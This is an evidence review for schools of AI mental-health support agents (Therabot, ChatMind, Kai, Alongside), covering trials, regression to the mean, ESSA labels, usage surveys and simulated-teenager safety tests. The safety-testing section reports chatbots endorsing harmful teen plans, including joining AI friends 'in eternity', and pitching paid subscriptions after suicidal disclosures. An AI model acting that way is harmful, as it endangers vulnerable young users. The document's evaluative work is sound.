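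After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waitlist group, a large difference for this field. The effect sizes were 0.84 for anxiety (confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for concerns about weight (0.26 to 1.37), but these intervals are wide. Only seven of the 210 participants dropped out over eight weeks, so dropout is very unlikely to explain the results.

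Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51 per cent reduction in depression symptoms among Therabot users. Their scores fell by 7.9 points over eight weeks, but the waitlist group's scores also fell, by 4.2 points, so about half of the users' improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot. Some of the rest may have come from receiving attention and expecting to improve.

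The trial tested Therabot with human supervision. Trained staff read every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted the participant if the reply was inappropriate. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it had given medical advice.

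Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight people given the chatbot. If all 6,000 students in a district the size of Corsicana used such an agent as heavily, with the same rate of mistakes, about 740 replies would need correcting. Staff would have to find them in conversations containing some 1.5 million student messages, and students would already have read them by then. Few schools could pay for this review, and without it they would be using an agent in conditions that Heinz and colleagues did not test.

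### ChatMind against ChatGPT

Many students already confide in ChatGPT, so a school needs to know what a specialised agent adds. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, using ChatMind, an app whose LLM follows solution-focused therapy. ChatMind asks what is troubling the user and what they hope for, then helps them choose a small next step.

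The researchers, most of them at a Czech university, recruited native English speakers online, nearly three-quarters of them from the United States and Canada. The participants' average age was 38. Over three weeks, 44 people were supposed to have nine sessions with ChatMind and 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran mainly on GPT-4o. Another 43 only filled in questionnaires.

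Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than with no intervention. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. ChatMind's PHQ-9 result was only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046), and the researchers used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction.

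ChatMind's users finished 0.2 points better than ChatGPT's, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points better to 2.2 points worse. ChatMind's special design may still add something, because the upper end of the interval is an advantage over ChatGPT about as large as ChatMind's measured advantage over no help. Kuta and colleagues had planned a pilot that could detect only a very large effect, of 1.24 standard deviations, and say that a bigger trial is needed.

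Dropout makes the comparison less reliable. According to the paper, 64 per cent of the ChatMind group, 60 per cent of the ChatGPT group and 65 per cent of the comparison group answered the final survey. A table in the same paper lists dropout rates of 66, 47 and 44 per cent for these groups, so the two sets of figures cannot be measuring the same thing. The figures on use are also hard to compare. ChatMind's software recorded that 39 per cent of its group had started all their sessions, while the 62 per cent for ChatGPT comes from participants' own weekly confirmations.

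The researchers told the comparison group not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the trial. This gives a cleaner estimate of a chatbot's effect, but a school cannot expect its students to obey such an instruction. The 0.2-point difference, though uncertain, is more relevant to a school where most troubled students already use ChatGPT.

Kuta and colleagues say that no adverse events were reported, but they list no questionnaire about adverse events among their measures. They excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. They recruited some participants through VOS, a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company, so the sample probably over-represented people who like such apps.

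### Kai against group therapy

The largest of the three trials tested Kai, an agent that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. Kai checks in with users every morning and evening and offers short exercises. Users can also chat with it freely between check-ins. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues reported the trial in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (April 2026). They randomised distressed Israeli university students to Kai (336), weekly group therapy (331) or a waitlist (328) for 12 weeks.

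The group therapy was a serious alternative in terms of staffing and contact time. A licensed psychologist led twelve 90-minute sessions, and students attended an average of 10.3 of them. But each group had about 20 students, so nobody can have had much individual attention.

At 12 weeks, Kai users had an advantage of 2.17 points over group therapy and 2.15 points over the waitlist on the 21-point GAD-7 anxiety scale, so group therapy did no better than waiting. A second paper from July, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives the average scores behind such differences.

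| Group | Anxiety at start | Anxiety at 12 weeks | Anxiety 3 months later | Depression at start | Depression at 12 weeks | Depression 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

Anxiety fell by only 0.9 points among the Kai users. More than half of the gap between them and the other two groups at 12 weeks arose because those groups got worse. Kai's advantage over the waitlist was about 0.43 baseline standard deviations, but the Kai users' own improvement was only about 0.2. A school that advertised the 0.43 figure as the amount by which students feel better would be misleading them.

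The claim that Kai was "better than group therapy" needs the same care. Kai did better on anxiety, but group therapy had no visible effect on it. The depression result is more informative because group therapy beat the waitlist by 1.25 points, and Kai beat group therapy by a further 0.65 points, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.30. Shoshani and colleagues had set a stricter significance threshold because they were testing several outcomes, and this result missed it. Still, the interval makes it unlikely that Kai was worse than group therapy for depression, which is a good result for a tool students can use at home at night.

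### Why the other students got worse

Israel and Iran were at war from 13 to 24 June 2025, in the middle of the trial, and missiles struck Israeli cities. Shoshani told Dolan that the trial took place during "a prolonged period of national stress and regional instability", and that this had probably influenced the results (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*).

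People on waitlists usually improve, as Tong and colleagues found, but depression in the Kai trial's waitlist group rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Furukawa and colleagues suspected that waitlists have a nocebo effect, but this explains the anxiety scores poorly, because anxiety rose by the same 1.2 points among students in group therapy, who weren't waiting for treatment. An outside event that affected everyone would explain the results better, but not completely, since symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell slightly in all three groups.

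The comparison between groups is still valid despite the war, because assignment was random and all the groups lived through the same months. However, the result comes from a crisis. Kai seems to have protected students from a rise in anxiety at a time when an always-available agent may be especially useful and a weekly meeting especially inadequate. In a quiet school term, students with no agent would probably do better than this waitlist did, but those with an agent might do better too, so it is unclear whether the gap would be larger or smaller.

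Among students who started above the clinical threshold for anxiety, 52 of 92 Kai users (57 per cent) had dropped below it at 12 weeks, compared with 10 of 96 in group therapy and 8 of 110 on the waitlist. The waitlist figure (7 per cent) looks oddly low, since high scorers tend to improve even without help. Repeating the trial in calmer circumstances would show how much of this was due to the war.

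### One trial in two papers

The July paper almost certainly reports the same trial as the April paper, although it describes 977 students rather than 995. Its registration and ethics approval numbers match those in the public ISRCTN trial registry's entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), which gives a final enrolment of 995 and links to the April results article. Both papers describe the same three groups over the same period and give an average age of 23.1. The July paper has seven fewer students in the Kai group, seven fewer in group therapy and four fewer on the waitlist, but gives 977 as the number randomised and does not explain the difference. A review that treated the papers as separate trials would count the same students twice and mistake the July results for confirmation of the April ones.

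The dates don't agree either. According to the April paper, the trial ran from 1 April to 27 October 2025, including the follow-up. To have had 12 weeks with Kai and another three months before the last questionnaire, every student must have started by about 4 May. But the registry entry, dated 12 May, gives enrolment as 10 May to 2 August.

The late registration is less serious than it sounds, because even a student who began on 1 April would not have reached 12 weeks until late June. But the entry lists six primary outcomes, and the April abstract leaves out one of them, substance use. Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), the trial's protocol, predicted that Kai would reduce substance use more than either comparator. The protocol also included a second experiment, in which 164 students would get Kai, individual counselling or a place on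 a waitlist. A school with a counsellor would learn more from that experiment than from a comparison with groups of 20, but both papers describe only the first experiment.

The registry lists the trial as self-funded. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes Kai, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. As a precaution, a research assistant with no link to the company randomised the students, and the analysts did not know which group was which. However, the students knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms.

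The July paper reports scores for all 977 students at 12 weeks. Every student may have answered, since they were earning course credit, but that would be extraordinary in a trial of this size. Some of the scores may instead be estimates, because the protocol planned to fill gaps by multiple imputation. Three months after the programme, 36 per cent of the students had dropped out, in nearly equal shares from each group.

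### Use, harm and later help-seeking

Students kept using Kai for far longer than people use most mental health apps, and 61 per cent were still active in the twelfth week. They sent an average of 221 messages over the 12 weeks and wrote about 1,640 words a week. The July paper's estimate of 82 minutes a week on Kai seems to be the word count divided by 20, since that ratio holds for every group of users, so it is probably not a separate measurement of time.

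Students who sent more messages improved more, though the messages may not have been the cause. The loneliest students wrote roughly 2,490 words a week, against 1,220 for the least lonely, and their anxiety fell further. This is encouraging if they applied what they had learned from Kai to their other relationships, but worrying if Kai replaced those relationships. The July paper uses loneliness to predict who benefits and does not report whether the students became more or less lonely, so its results don't show which happened.

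Dolan also reports that Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, which may mean that some were using Kai as a substitute. The researchers had predicted this in their protocol, partly because they expected students who felt better to see less need for therapy. This is a good outcome for a student with mild exam nerves and saves a counsellor's time, but it could delay treatment for a student who is seriously ill.

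ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events. Four of the 336 Kai users and 5 of the 331 students in group therapy had minor, temporary increases in distress. But average anxiety in the therapy group rose by more than a point, so many more than five students must have felt worse. The recording system evidently missed most ordinary deterioration in that group, and may have done so among Kai users too. By the rule of three, no serious events among 336 Kai users is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9 per cent.

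Like Therabot, Kai had human staff supporting it. Software screened messages for signs of acute distress and gave out hotline numbers, and licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student. A press release on EurekAlert! describes a human support team available around the clock. The July paper doesn't report how often the clinicians stepped in, so a school cannot tell from it how many staff such a service would need. The paper also doesn't name the LLM that Kai ran on, so it is hard to check whether a version on sale today is the one the students used.

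### Agents with a narrower job

Some researchers have given AI a smaller role within a treatment that already works. In an October 2026 study, AI gave people feedback during an online CBT programme for social anxiety, which a therapist usually provides. According to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), participants expected more from a human, but their anxiety fell almost as much when the feedback came from AI.

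This approach could suit schools. Human guidance, the expensive part, was included in nearly all the successful online programmes for children that Dülsen and Baumeister reviewed. If an LLM could take over some of that guidance, more children could have a programme backed by decent evidence, and the AI would have far less freedom to discuss dangerous subjects. Researchers would still have to test this with children.

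Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, added an LLM chatbot to therapist-led group CBT for Romanian university students. Their pilot mainly assessed whether the combination was practical and acceptable, so it cannot show how much the chatbot contributed.

### What exists for minors

None of the trials of Therabot, ChatMind or Kai enrolled anyone under 18. Other sizeable trials of LLM agents have also recruited adults. One compared Flourish, a well-being app, with a waitlist among 486 US undergraduates, and another enrolled about 1,200 women in Mexico.

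The randomised Woebot trials with teenagers tested a scripted chatbot, and Cohen's evaluation of Alongside had no comparison group. Shoshani and colleagues cite a 2022 longitudinal study by Vertsberger and colleagues of adolescents who used Kai, but it was not randomised and involved an earlier version of Kai.

Hawke and colleagues reviewed chatbots for young people seeking treatment and found six studies with numerical results. Three were trials of Woebot. Two others had no comparison group, and one of these, a small study, reported improvements of 1.95 standard deviations in stress and 1.53 in depression. The Kai users, also measured before and after, improved by about 0.2 on both anxiety and depression. Without comparison groups, these results do not show that the product in the small study was eight times better than Kai.

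A seller who says a randomised trial supports its agent for under-18s should be able to give the trial's registration number. A school can use it to look up the participants' ages, the comparator and the planned outcomes in a few minutes.

### From 23-year-olds to 12-year-olds

The adult trials have some relevance to schools. CBT techniques help anxious children and teenagers as well as adults, online and in clinics. A 17-year-old probably has more in common with the youngest Kai users than with a 12-year-old. For older teenagers with mild or moderate symptoms, the Kai trial is a fair reason to expect some benefit.

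That expectation weakens quickly for younger students. Shoshani and colleagues found that age made no difference to the results, but they compared only students aged 18 to 32, with a mean age of 23.1 and a standard deviation of 2.4 years. A 12-year-old is more than four and a half standard deviations below that mean.

Besides CBT, Kai draws on dialectical behaviour therapy and mindfulness. WISE Teens taught dialectical behaviour therapy to younger pupils and the MYRIAD lessons taught them mindfulness, but neither course helped pupils on average. An agent might do better than a class, but these two studies are the closest evidence on what happens when a school offers such techniques to everyone at that age.

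How well an agent works also depends on what its users write. The Kai students' averages work out at nearly 90 words per message, enough to describe a situation and how they felt about it. A 12-year-old may type only "idk, bad day", which gives the agent little to respond to and the software that screens for danger little to check. Younger children may also find it harder to examine their own thoughts, which many CBT exercises require. Their depression can show up mainly as irritability, which the PHQ-9 does not cover.

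The adults in these trials chose to take part, and the researchers excluded some of the most vulnerable people. The Kai trial, for example, left out people who were acutely suicidal or psychotic, or who were already having therapy or taking psychiatric medication. A school that gives an agent to every pupil includes pupils in all these groups, as well as children who never asked for it and may use it only because a teacher told them to.

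Children may differ from university students most in what they can do about their problems. A university student who is miserable at home can move out, see a doctor alone or drop a course, but a 12-year-old with a violent parent can do none of these things and needs an adult to act. An agent might soothe that child every evening and lower their anxiety score without changing the cause. The adult trials measured success mainly by how people felt. For a child, it also matters whether the agent brought in a responsible adult in time. A fall in the intention to seek help could be the most dangerous result for children, even though it looks tolerable among 23-year-olds.

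## School records and student surveys

Schools that already use a support agent have evidence from in-app questionnaires, attendance registers and alert logs. Unlike the evidence from the trials of Therabot, ChatMind and Kai, it comes from minors. But the students chose whether to use the agent, so its effect is hard to separate from differences between the students who used it and those who didn't.

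### The Alongside evaluation

The fullest published record of this kind is Cohen's evaluation of Alongside in five public schools in Texas and New Mexico in the first half of 2024. The schools had 3,419 eligible students aged 10 to 18, but the main analysis included few of them.

| Stage | Students | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3,419 | 100% |
| Signed in to Alongside | 2,804 | 82% |
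| Agreed to share their data | 1,356 | 40% |
| Completed the first questionnaires | 1,114 | 33% |
| Also completed a chat beyond the introductory session | 301 | 9% |
| Had a distress score at the start and at three months | 85 | 2.5% |
| Had a distress score at the start and at one month | 43 | 1.3% |

The primary outcome was general distress on the 40-point YP-CORE. Among the 43 students measured at one month, the average fell from 14.33 to 12.42, an effect size of about 0.26. The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.7 points for this fall. Among the 85 students measured at three months, the average fell from 14.67 to 14.05, a change that could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 85 improved by more than measurement error would explain, and nine worsened by that much.

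The two results come largely from different students, so they don't establish that an early benefit wore off. Only 26 students completed questionnaires at all three points, and the mix of schools changed between one month and three months. The three-month questionnaires also overlapped with state tests in Texas, which may have raised distress and hidden a benefit.

Hopelessness fell from 3.6 to 3.0 on a 12-point scale by three months, the only significant result among ten comparisons on secondary outcomes such as depression, anxiety and loneliness. How much students used the app did not predict how much their distress changed. Few used it heavily, and the students in the analysis averaged 3.3 chat sessions and about 18 minutes of chatting over three months.

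The missing students are a bigger problem than small numbers alone would be, because distress partly determined who was missing. At one school, over 36 per cent of students screened positive for thoughts of self-harm, which overwhelmed the counsellors and made the team reluctant to press for follow-up questionnaires. Another school collected students' devices before the last questionnaire, and students could not open it on their own phones.

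Alongside funded the research and collected the data, and two of its employees helped write the paper. The Northwestern University researchers who analyzed the data registered their plan in advance and published the disappointing results along with the good one. This is better practice than most companies in this market follow. But an expert interviewed in Harvard's *how close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) describes an unnamed school platform with closely matching numbers and calls the evidence for it "almost nonexistent". That is a fair description of the evidence that the product works. The study had no comparison group, so even the one-month improvement could be the ordinary effect of time.

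The evaluation also tested an earlier version of Alongside, in which generative AI wrote only validating statements, so it provides very little evidence about how students fare with an agent that writes more of the conversation.

### Why the most distressed students improved

The most encouraging result came from students who started with clinically elevated distress on the YP-CORE. Among the 42 such students measured at three months, the average score improved by 3.2 points, from 20.95 to 17.71. Much or all of that improvement could have happened without the agent because of regression to the mean, so the result does not by itself show that a school should offer the agent to its most distressed students.

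A student's score on a given day reflects both their usual level of distress and whatever has happened that week. Anyone who picks out the high scorers will pick some students who are always distressed and some who are having an unusually bad week. By the next questionnaire, many of the bad weeks have passed, so the group's average falls. The expected fall depends on the test-retest correlation r, which measures how closely students' first scores predict their later ones (1 is a perfect match, 0 no relation):

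expected fall = (1 − r) × (average of the high scorers − average of everyone)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.5 × (20.95 − 14.67), or about 3.1 points without any treatment. The observed fall was 3.2.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends on it. The expected fall would be 1.9 points with a correlation of 0.7, and 4.4 with 0.3. The assumption can be checked against the published averages. If 42 of the 85 students went from 20.95 to 17.71, the other 43 must have gone from about 8.5 to 10.5. The calmer students got worse while the distressed ones got better, as expected from regression to the mean. The gap between the two groups shrank from 12.4 points to 7.2, or 58 per cent of the original, which suggests a correlation of nearly 0.6. At that value, regression accounts for about 2.6 points of the distressed students' improvement. The remaining 0.6 equals the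 average fall across the whole sample.

An agent that helped distressed students but upset calm ones could also have produced the same averages. Only a comparison group could show which explanation is right.

### The claim about suicidal thoughts

In a press release about its annual youth report, Alongside (2025) announced that 76 per cent of high-risk students reported no suicidal thoughts after three months of using the product. The press release does not give the number of students behind this percentage. Alongside attributed its outcome data to research by Northwestern University, but the paper by Cohen and her Northwestern colleagues contains no result on suicidal thoughts.

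Even if the figure is accurate, regression to the mean makes it hard to interpret. If the high-risk group consists of students who reported suicidal thoughts at the start, the rate of such thoughts in the group begins at 100 per cent and can only fall. Suppose each student in a population has suicidal thoughts in one week out of four, at random. A survey in any given week picks out a quarter of them. Three months later, 75 per cent of the students it picked out will report no suicidal thoughts, although nothing about them has changed. Real students vary more, and some have such thoughts nearly all the time, so the figure without help could well be lower than 75 per cent. Nobody can tell how much lower without following similar students who did not have the agent.

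Alongside's safety procedure may also have affected the answers. A student whose questionnaire answer had triggered an alert to the school, and who disliked what followed, had a good reason to answer "no" the next time. Other students may have improved because a counsellor saw them after the alert. That would be a benefit, but a school could get much of it from a questionnaire and a counsellor alone. Students in the worst state may not have answered the second time.

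The same press release states that 25 per cent of students with clinically significant anxiety no longer met diagnostic criteria after using Alongside. Cohen's team measured anxiety only with the two-question GAD-2, which can suggest that a student needs assessment but cannot diagnose an anxiety disorder. This claim, too, is about students whom Alongside selected for high scores.

### What an ESSA label covers

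Alongside also advertises evidence labels based on the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main US federal law on schools. The law sorts evidence for school programmes into four levels, and some federal grants pay only for programmes in the top three.

| Level | Name | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| I | Strong | A well-designed randomised trial |
| II | Moderate | A quasi-experimental study, which compares users with similar non-users but does not assign them at random |
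| III | Promising | A correlation between use and better outcomes, with statistical adjustment for differences between students |
| IV | Demonstrates a rationale | A reasoned case from existing research, with continuing efforts to study the effects |

One study that finds a significant benefit on one relevant outcome can be enough for the top three levels, and the maker does not have to look for harm.

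Level III is a low standard of evidence. The classroom app Seesaw announced that it had met it with a study in one Oklahoma district, where young pupils whose families engaged more often with their Seesaw work had better literacy results. But those families may also read to their children more, which could explain the results. A correlation like this would also be enough for Alongside's Level III label, so a school should ask to see the study behind it.

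Alongside's Level II label comes from *Alongside ESSA Level II Study (2024-25)* (2025), which Henschel, Bautista and Alberti of the education-technology company Instructure prepared for Alongside. They compared 416 students who used the product with 59 who did not, all in grades 5 to 12 at three Texas schools. Users attended 94 per cent of school days and non-users 92 per cent, or 5.2 absences against 6.5 over 86 days. The researchers found no significant difference in disciplinary referrals or on any of seven measures of mental health and social skills, such as emotional problems and sense of belonging.

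The attendance result is weaker than the label suggests. If the nine outcomes are unrelated, a product that does nothing has roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one significant result in its favour. Attendance may also affect app use, since a student who is often absent is more likely to miss the class where a teacher introduces the app. Henschel and colleagues adjusted for students' gender and starting scores, and weighted the groups to make them more alike. These methods cannot correct for later events, such as an illness in December that kept a student away from both school and the app.

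The mental health results don't prove that Alongside is useless either. With only 59 non-users, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations or more, and a product offered to all students would probably have a smaller effect.

In its announcement of the label, Alongside (2026) reported "20% fewer absences" and did not mention the mental health results. Its chief executive, Jay Goyal, explained the improvement by saying that students with tools for stress and "big emotions" are more likely to attend. Henschel's data do not support that explanation, because users did no better than non-users on emotional problems or managing emotions. The company also told districts that better attendance brings in money, about $36 per student per day in Texas. That revenue may be a good reason for a finance director to be interested, but it is not evidence of whether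 the agent is safe.

Having any such label still puts Alongside ahead of most competitors. Instructure and the nonprofit InnovateEDU analysed 150 common classroom tools and found that 60 per cent of those designed for education lacked evidence that ESSA recognises, according to GovTech's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence*. But ESSA's levels suit reading software better than support agents. Pupils mostly lose time if a reading app fails, whereas a support agent can give a suicidal student a harmful reply. A product could earn a Level I label for better attendance without anyone having checked for harmful replies.

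### How many young people already ask AI

The Level II study compared users of one product with non-users. In similar survey comparisons for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users look worse off than non-users rather than better off.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative panel run by the RAND Corporation. In that survey, 19.2 per cent of respondents aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reported a figure of 13.1 per cent for February and March of the same year. The wording of the question changed slightly, which may explain some of the rise.

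Regular use apparently did not grow. In the first survey, 65.5 per cent of users sought such advice at least monthly, or 8.6 per cent of all respondents. In the second, 42.8 per cent of users did, or 8.2 per cent of all respondents. The increase in overall use therefore came from people who sought advice less than once a month.

In a survey of English schools, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues found that 2.7 per cent of students had used AI for mental health support in the past year (*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, 2026). But a survey by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity, found that 25 per cent of teenagers in England and Wales had used chatbots for this purpose, according to NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). At the University of Bath, 25.1 per cent of students who responded to a survey had done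 so, according to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, US, November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 | Ever asking a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Oxford, England, February to May 2025 | 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18 | AI as a source of mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
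| Youth Endowment Fund, England and Wales, 2025 | Teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Chatbots for mental health advice and support | 25% |
| Bath, published November 2026 | 2,020 university students | Generative AI for mental health support in the past six months | 25.1% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the survey questions. The Oxford researchers listed AI among sources of support ranging from websites to specialist clinics. A 14-year-old who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before a test might not consider that mental health support, but would answer "yes" to the American question. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) cites a review in which published estimates ran from 3 to 70 per cent of AI users. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise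 suggests that such figures may measure different things.

Non-response adds to the uncertainty. Nearly 8,000 of the English students stopped before reaching the question about support. University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports a response rate of 9.1 per cent at the university. At the extreme, if none of the students who ignored the invitation had used AI for support, the true figure for the university would be 2.3 per cent.

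In these surveys, a minority of students overall ask a chatbot about their mental health, and fewer do so every month. Even among the Bath students with very low wellbeing, the share was little more than a third. For most students, whatever they normally do is therefore a more realistic comparator than ChatGPT in a trial of a support agent.

### Why users have worse mental health

Students in the English survey were more likely to use AI for support if they had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, had ever harmed themselves, or were often lonely. In a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, those who asked AI about health had 52 per cent greater odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46 per cent greater odds for depression, according to University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026). This does not show that AI caused either condition,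 as the university acknowledges.

A survey taken at one point in time can make a helpful chatbot look harmful, because distressed students may be more likely to seek help. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students are distressed, that 30 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others ask a chatbot for advice, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Of the 140 users, 60 (43 per cent) would be distressed, compared with 140 of the 860 non-users (16 per cent). If the chatbot instead cured a quarter of its distressed users, 32 per cent of users would still be distressed, about twice the rate among non-users.

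The same pattern appears among young people who see a doctor. McBain and colleagues found that 27.7 per cent of those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had used a chatbot for advice, a higher share than among those who had not. Few people would conclude from this that talking to a physician harms mental health. Other circumstances can also lead to both distress and chatbot use. In the English data, students who often went short of food were more likely to use AI for support, even after the researchers accounted for their symptoms.

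None of this shows that chatbots are harmless. Cindy Liu, who led a study of 675 US college students, told Neuroscience News that the students most drawn to AI may also be the most vulnerable to its risks. If so, average results for all users could hide harm to those who rely on it most. Researchers could learn more by assessing students before and after they start using a chatbot, and more still by randomising access.

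Of the 662 English users, 92.1 per cent had also received other support, and 46.1 per cent had used health or social care services. Still, 63.2 per cent wanted more support than they had, and 52 students had used only AI. In the American survey, 63.3 per cent of users had told nobody, and 16.4 per cent had told a trusted adult. A school agent that alerts staff could bring some of these students to an adult's attention, unless the alerts lead them to avoid it.

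### What alert counts can show

Sellers often present the number of alerts as proof that an agent finds such students. Alongside, for example, reported that it had identified 2 per cent of students and connected them to school staff. But an alert log leaves out the students the agent missed, so two hypothetical schools with 1,000 students each can report the same count even if the agent missed far more students at one of them.

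| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Students in danger | 15 | 60 |
| Students who set off an alert | 20 | 20 |
| Alerts that were correct | 12 | 12 |
| Students in danger whom the agent missed | 3 | 48 |
| Share of students in danger whom it found | 80% | 20% |

Both schools would report that the agent flagged 2 per cent of students and that most alerts were correct. In Common Sense Media's tests, Alongside missed at least one case, marking a disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None".

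National figures suggest that 2 per cent is well below the share of students who have such thoughts. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which 20.4 per cent of US high school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5 per cent reported ever having attempted it. These figures don't give Alongside's miss rate, because its users include younger children and many of the students at risk may never have mentioned it to Kiwi. But a principal relying on the software would not learn about either a student who kept quiet or one whose message it misread.

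A well-documented report that an agent "saved" a student, like the Christmas alert in Corsicana, can establish that the student disclosed something serious, that the software recognised it, and that an adult responded within minutes. Schools should collect such cases, including the ones that went badly. But a case cannot show that the student would have died without the alert. Fewer than half as many students report attempting suicide as report considering it, and far fewer die. Some would have told a friend, a parent or a counsellor, and a student willing to confide in a chatbot that warns it will tell the school may already have been close to asking for help.

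Alongside could have estimated how many cases its chat screening missed by comparing the results with students' questionnaire answers. If 100 students reported thoughts of self-harm on the questionnaire and the chat screening flagged 30 of them over the same period, it missed the other 70. Cohen's paper does not include this comparison. The comparison would still miss students who hid their thoughts from both, but it would take almost no extra work because the company already holds the data.

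A school also needs to plan for what such a check may find. At one of Cohen's five schools, 36 per cent of students screened positive. At that rate, staff in a school of 700 would have about 250 students to follow up. Unless someone sorts those students by urgency, the ones in most danger could wait behind dozens of others.

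## Simulated conversations and crisis-detection tests

Testers who create a simulated student know exactly what the agent should catch, which a school cannot learn from its alert log. Simulation also lets them test dangerous conversations without putting a real student at risk, both before any students use the agent and whenever the developer changes the model.

### Playing a distressed teenager

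In the simplest method, an adult poses as a teenager and follows a fixed case description, or vignette. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested ten chatbots this way, from ChatGPT to companion apps. The three invented teenagers were a depressed 15-year-old girl, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law. Each teenager asked the chatbot to approve two bad ideas and pressed it for a clear answer.

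The chatbots explicitly endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals. Nine of the ten supported the girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to AI friends, three supported the younger boy's date with a 24-year-old teacher, and none approved of cocaine. All ten reacted immediately to explicit talk of suicide, but three endorsed the girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity". Clark alone chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and scored the replies, so another tester might have received different answers or scored them differently.

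Role-players can also improvise from a persona, a short description of someone's life and problems. Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, played a high school student with social anxiety and a college student with depression. They held 20 conversations with five chatbots popular among young people, as available in autumn 2024, and scored the chatbots with a 41-item checklist called CAPE-II. The chatbots got 89 per cent of the available points for avoiding harmful statements and misinformation, but only 39 per cent for monitoring and responding to risk. Two suggested a paid subscription after the tester disclosed suicidal thoughts. Snapchat's chatbot always recognised when a user needed more help, but it pushed mental health resources on users with mild symptoms too, which the testers found off-putting.

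In a pilot, agreement among the three raters was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.81 after they discussed their differences and clarified the checklist. Each evaluation took nearly an hour, which helps explain why many researchers now have a second LLM play the teenager.

*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot for people aged 14 to 29 with such artificial users. The chatbot ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o and delivered behavioural activation, a treatment that helps depressed people plan rewarding activities. Ten psychotherapists and trainees rated 48 sessions. They gave the chatbot an average of 4.0 out of 6 for delivering the treatment, where 3 is satisfactory, and 5.9 out of 6 for safety.

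The safety score is limited evidence that the chatbot is safe. Some of the artificial users had suicidal thoughts written into their descriptions, but none mentioned them, so the test never reached the chatbot's crisis instructions. The experts also found the artificial users far too easy, rating their difficulty at 1.2 out of 6. These users went along with nearly everything, whereas real patients often can't think of a single activity they enjoy. In two sessions, the chatbot lost track of the treatment when the user kept asking general questions or doubting that the plan would help. None of the 48 sessions contained an unsafe reply, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent, even with users this easy.

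Testers can make the simulated user resist the chatbot's suggestions. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) uses scenarios about teenagers written by clinicians, and its software copies a conversation at important moments. If the chatbot suggests telling a parent, the teenager agrees in one copy and refuses in the other, which shows whether the chatbot gives up after the first refusal.

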